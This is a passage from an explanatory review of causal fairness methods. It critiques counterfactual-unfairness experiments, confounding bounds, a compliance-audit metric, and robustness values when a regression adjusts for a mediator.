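3. Use the refitted model to work out the grades and test scores each student would have had if their race were different, and measure how much the original predictor's output changes.

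Counterfactual unfairness is the average squared change. With more than two inputs, a search finds which correlations within a chosen limit maximize this unfairness.

In the law-school data, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and faster again above 0.9. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a small error in the causal model caused the first rise and numerical problems caused the last. A second experiment, also with race as the attribute, used the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service to predict health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. The pattern was similar. In both experiments, unfairness stayed below that of ordinary predictors trained with or without race.

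The comparison does not use the same measure for ordinary and fair predictors. For ordinary predictors, Kilbertus and colleagues measured how much the predictions differed from the fair predictor's, rather than how much they would change with a person's race. Measuring the difference from the fair predictor would count a model that gave everyone the same prediction as unfair, even though changing someone's race could not change its prediction.

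The hidden causes in these two experiments also affect only the inputs, not race, so neither experiment tests a cause like rural upbringing, which affects the attribute itself. In a linear version of the law-school model, a hidden cause that affects only the inputs would not confound the total effect of race on either input, so it would produce no counterfactual unfairness. The unfairness in the experiments must therefore come from nonlinear relationships or the fitting procedure.

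### Bounds on direct and indirect effects

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, allow hidden causes to affect the attribute. They use the Standard Fairness Model and calculate upper and lower bounds on the direct, indirect and confounded effects. The width of the bounds depends on a number, Γ, which is 1 when there is no hidden confounding. For a yes-or-no attribute, Γ limits how much knowing the hidden cause could change the odds that someone has the attribute. If a person's measured characteristics give them a 50% chance of having it and Γ is 2, knowing the hidden cause could move that chance to anywhere between 33% and 67%.

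Chernozhukov and colleagues criticise limits of this kind because they restrict the largest change in the odds, even though the bias depends on averages. If the hidden cause has a normal distribution, for example, there may be no finite Γ that is large enough, however weak the confounding is.

Schröder and colleagues also train a neural network to keep these bounds close to zero. They tested it on simulated datasets of 20,000 people, each with a yes-or-no attribute, confounder, mediator and outcome. The table gives the bounds for one dataset, averaged over five runs. Accuracy is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

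| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no fairness limit | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | 0.82 |
| fairness limit, assuming no hidden cause | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.79 |
| fairness limit on the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.76 |

Accuracy can fall much further, as in another dataset, where it dropped from 0.80 to 0.52 with the worst-case limit. A model whose predictions barely differ between people can easily meet any limit on the attribute's effect.

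Schröder and colleagues probably test only weak confounding in their simulations. They raise the hidden variable's average, which they call the "confounding level", from 1 to 4, but the variable's variance in the printed equations is only about 0.02 at every level. A hidden variable confounds through differences between people, and raising its average mainly makes the attribute and the outcome less common for everyone.

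They also predicted the sentences of drug offenders in the US Survey of Prison Inmates, with race as the attribute and criminal history as the mediator. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white prisoners than for white ones. The model trained with Γ = 2 predicted similar sentences for both groups, but its mean squared error was 5.0, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary model. No one knows the true effects in these data, so the experiment cannot show whether the bounds contain them. The analysis also includes only people with sentences of up to a year, so it selects them on the outcome.

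### Testing a compliance finding

In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) propose that an institution publish its causal graph before using a model and state which paths from the attribute are acceptable. An auditor then calculates the Causal Harm Rate, the share of people whose yes-or-no prediction would change if changing the attribute affected the prediction only through the forbidden paths. Kareem and Çeliktaş treat a rate above 0.05 as a violation.

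One simulation generated 10,000 credit applicants from Palestine Monetary Authority summary statistics. When gender directly affected approval, the rate was 0.43. The rate was then recalculated with a hidden yes-or-no confounder, whose strength increased from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval fell to about 0.21 but stayed above 0.05, so the finding of a violation did not change. In the German Credit dataset of 1,000 people, the rate for sex was 0.204, and the lower end of the interval never fell below 0.172.

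Without a benchmark, an auditor cannot tell whether a strength of 1.5 is a demanding test. The result also depends much more on the causal graph than on the hidden confounder. When Kareem and Çeliktaş removed the arrow from gender to approval from the auditor's graph, the rate fell from 0.43 to 0.012 and the audit missed the discrimination. An institution could therefore pass the audit by publishing a graph without that arrow.

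Another of the paper's simulations penalises applicants over 55 as a form of indirect gender discrimination. The reported rate for the path through age is 0.386, but the true rate should be zero because age does not depend on gender in the simulation. Adding a hidden confounder would not reveal this mistake.

### Robustness when the regression includes a mediator

Sensitivity analysis for confounding does not test whether the auditor has adjusted for a mediator. Cinelli and Hazlett assume that the measured covariates come before the treatment. If the auditor of the hiring model ignores this assumption, the robustness value can be highest for the estimate furthest from the true total effect of −0.6.

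| Adjusted for | Coefficient on observance | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.9 | 82% |
| upbringing | −0.6 | 68% |
| availability | −0.5 | 65% |
| upbringing and availability | −0.2 | 100% |

The last regression leaves no variation for an omitted variable to explain, so the estimate passes every test for unmeasured confounding. However, it misses two-thirds of the total effect.

Correcting for confounding can make the estimate of the total effect worse. Suppose the auditor has adjusted only for availability and guesses exactly how strongly upbringing confounds the estimate. The correction moves the estimate from −0.5 to −0.2, further from the total effect, because it removes the confounding bias that was offsetting the overcontrol bias.
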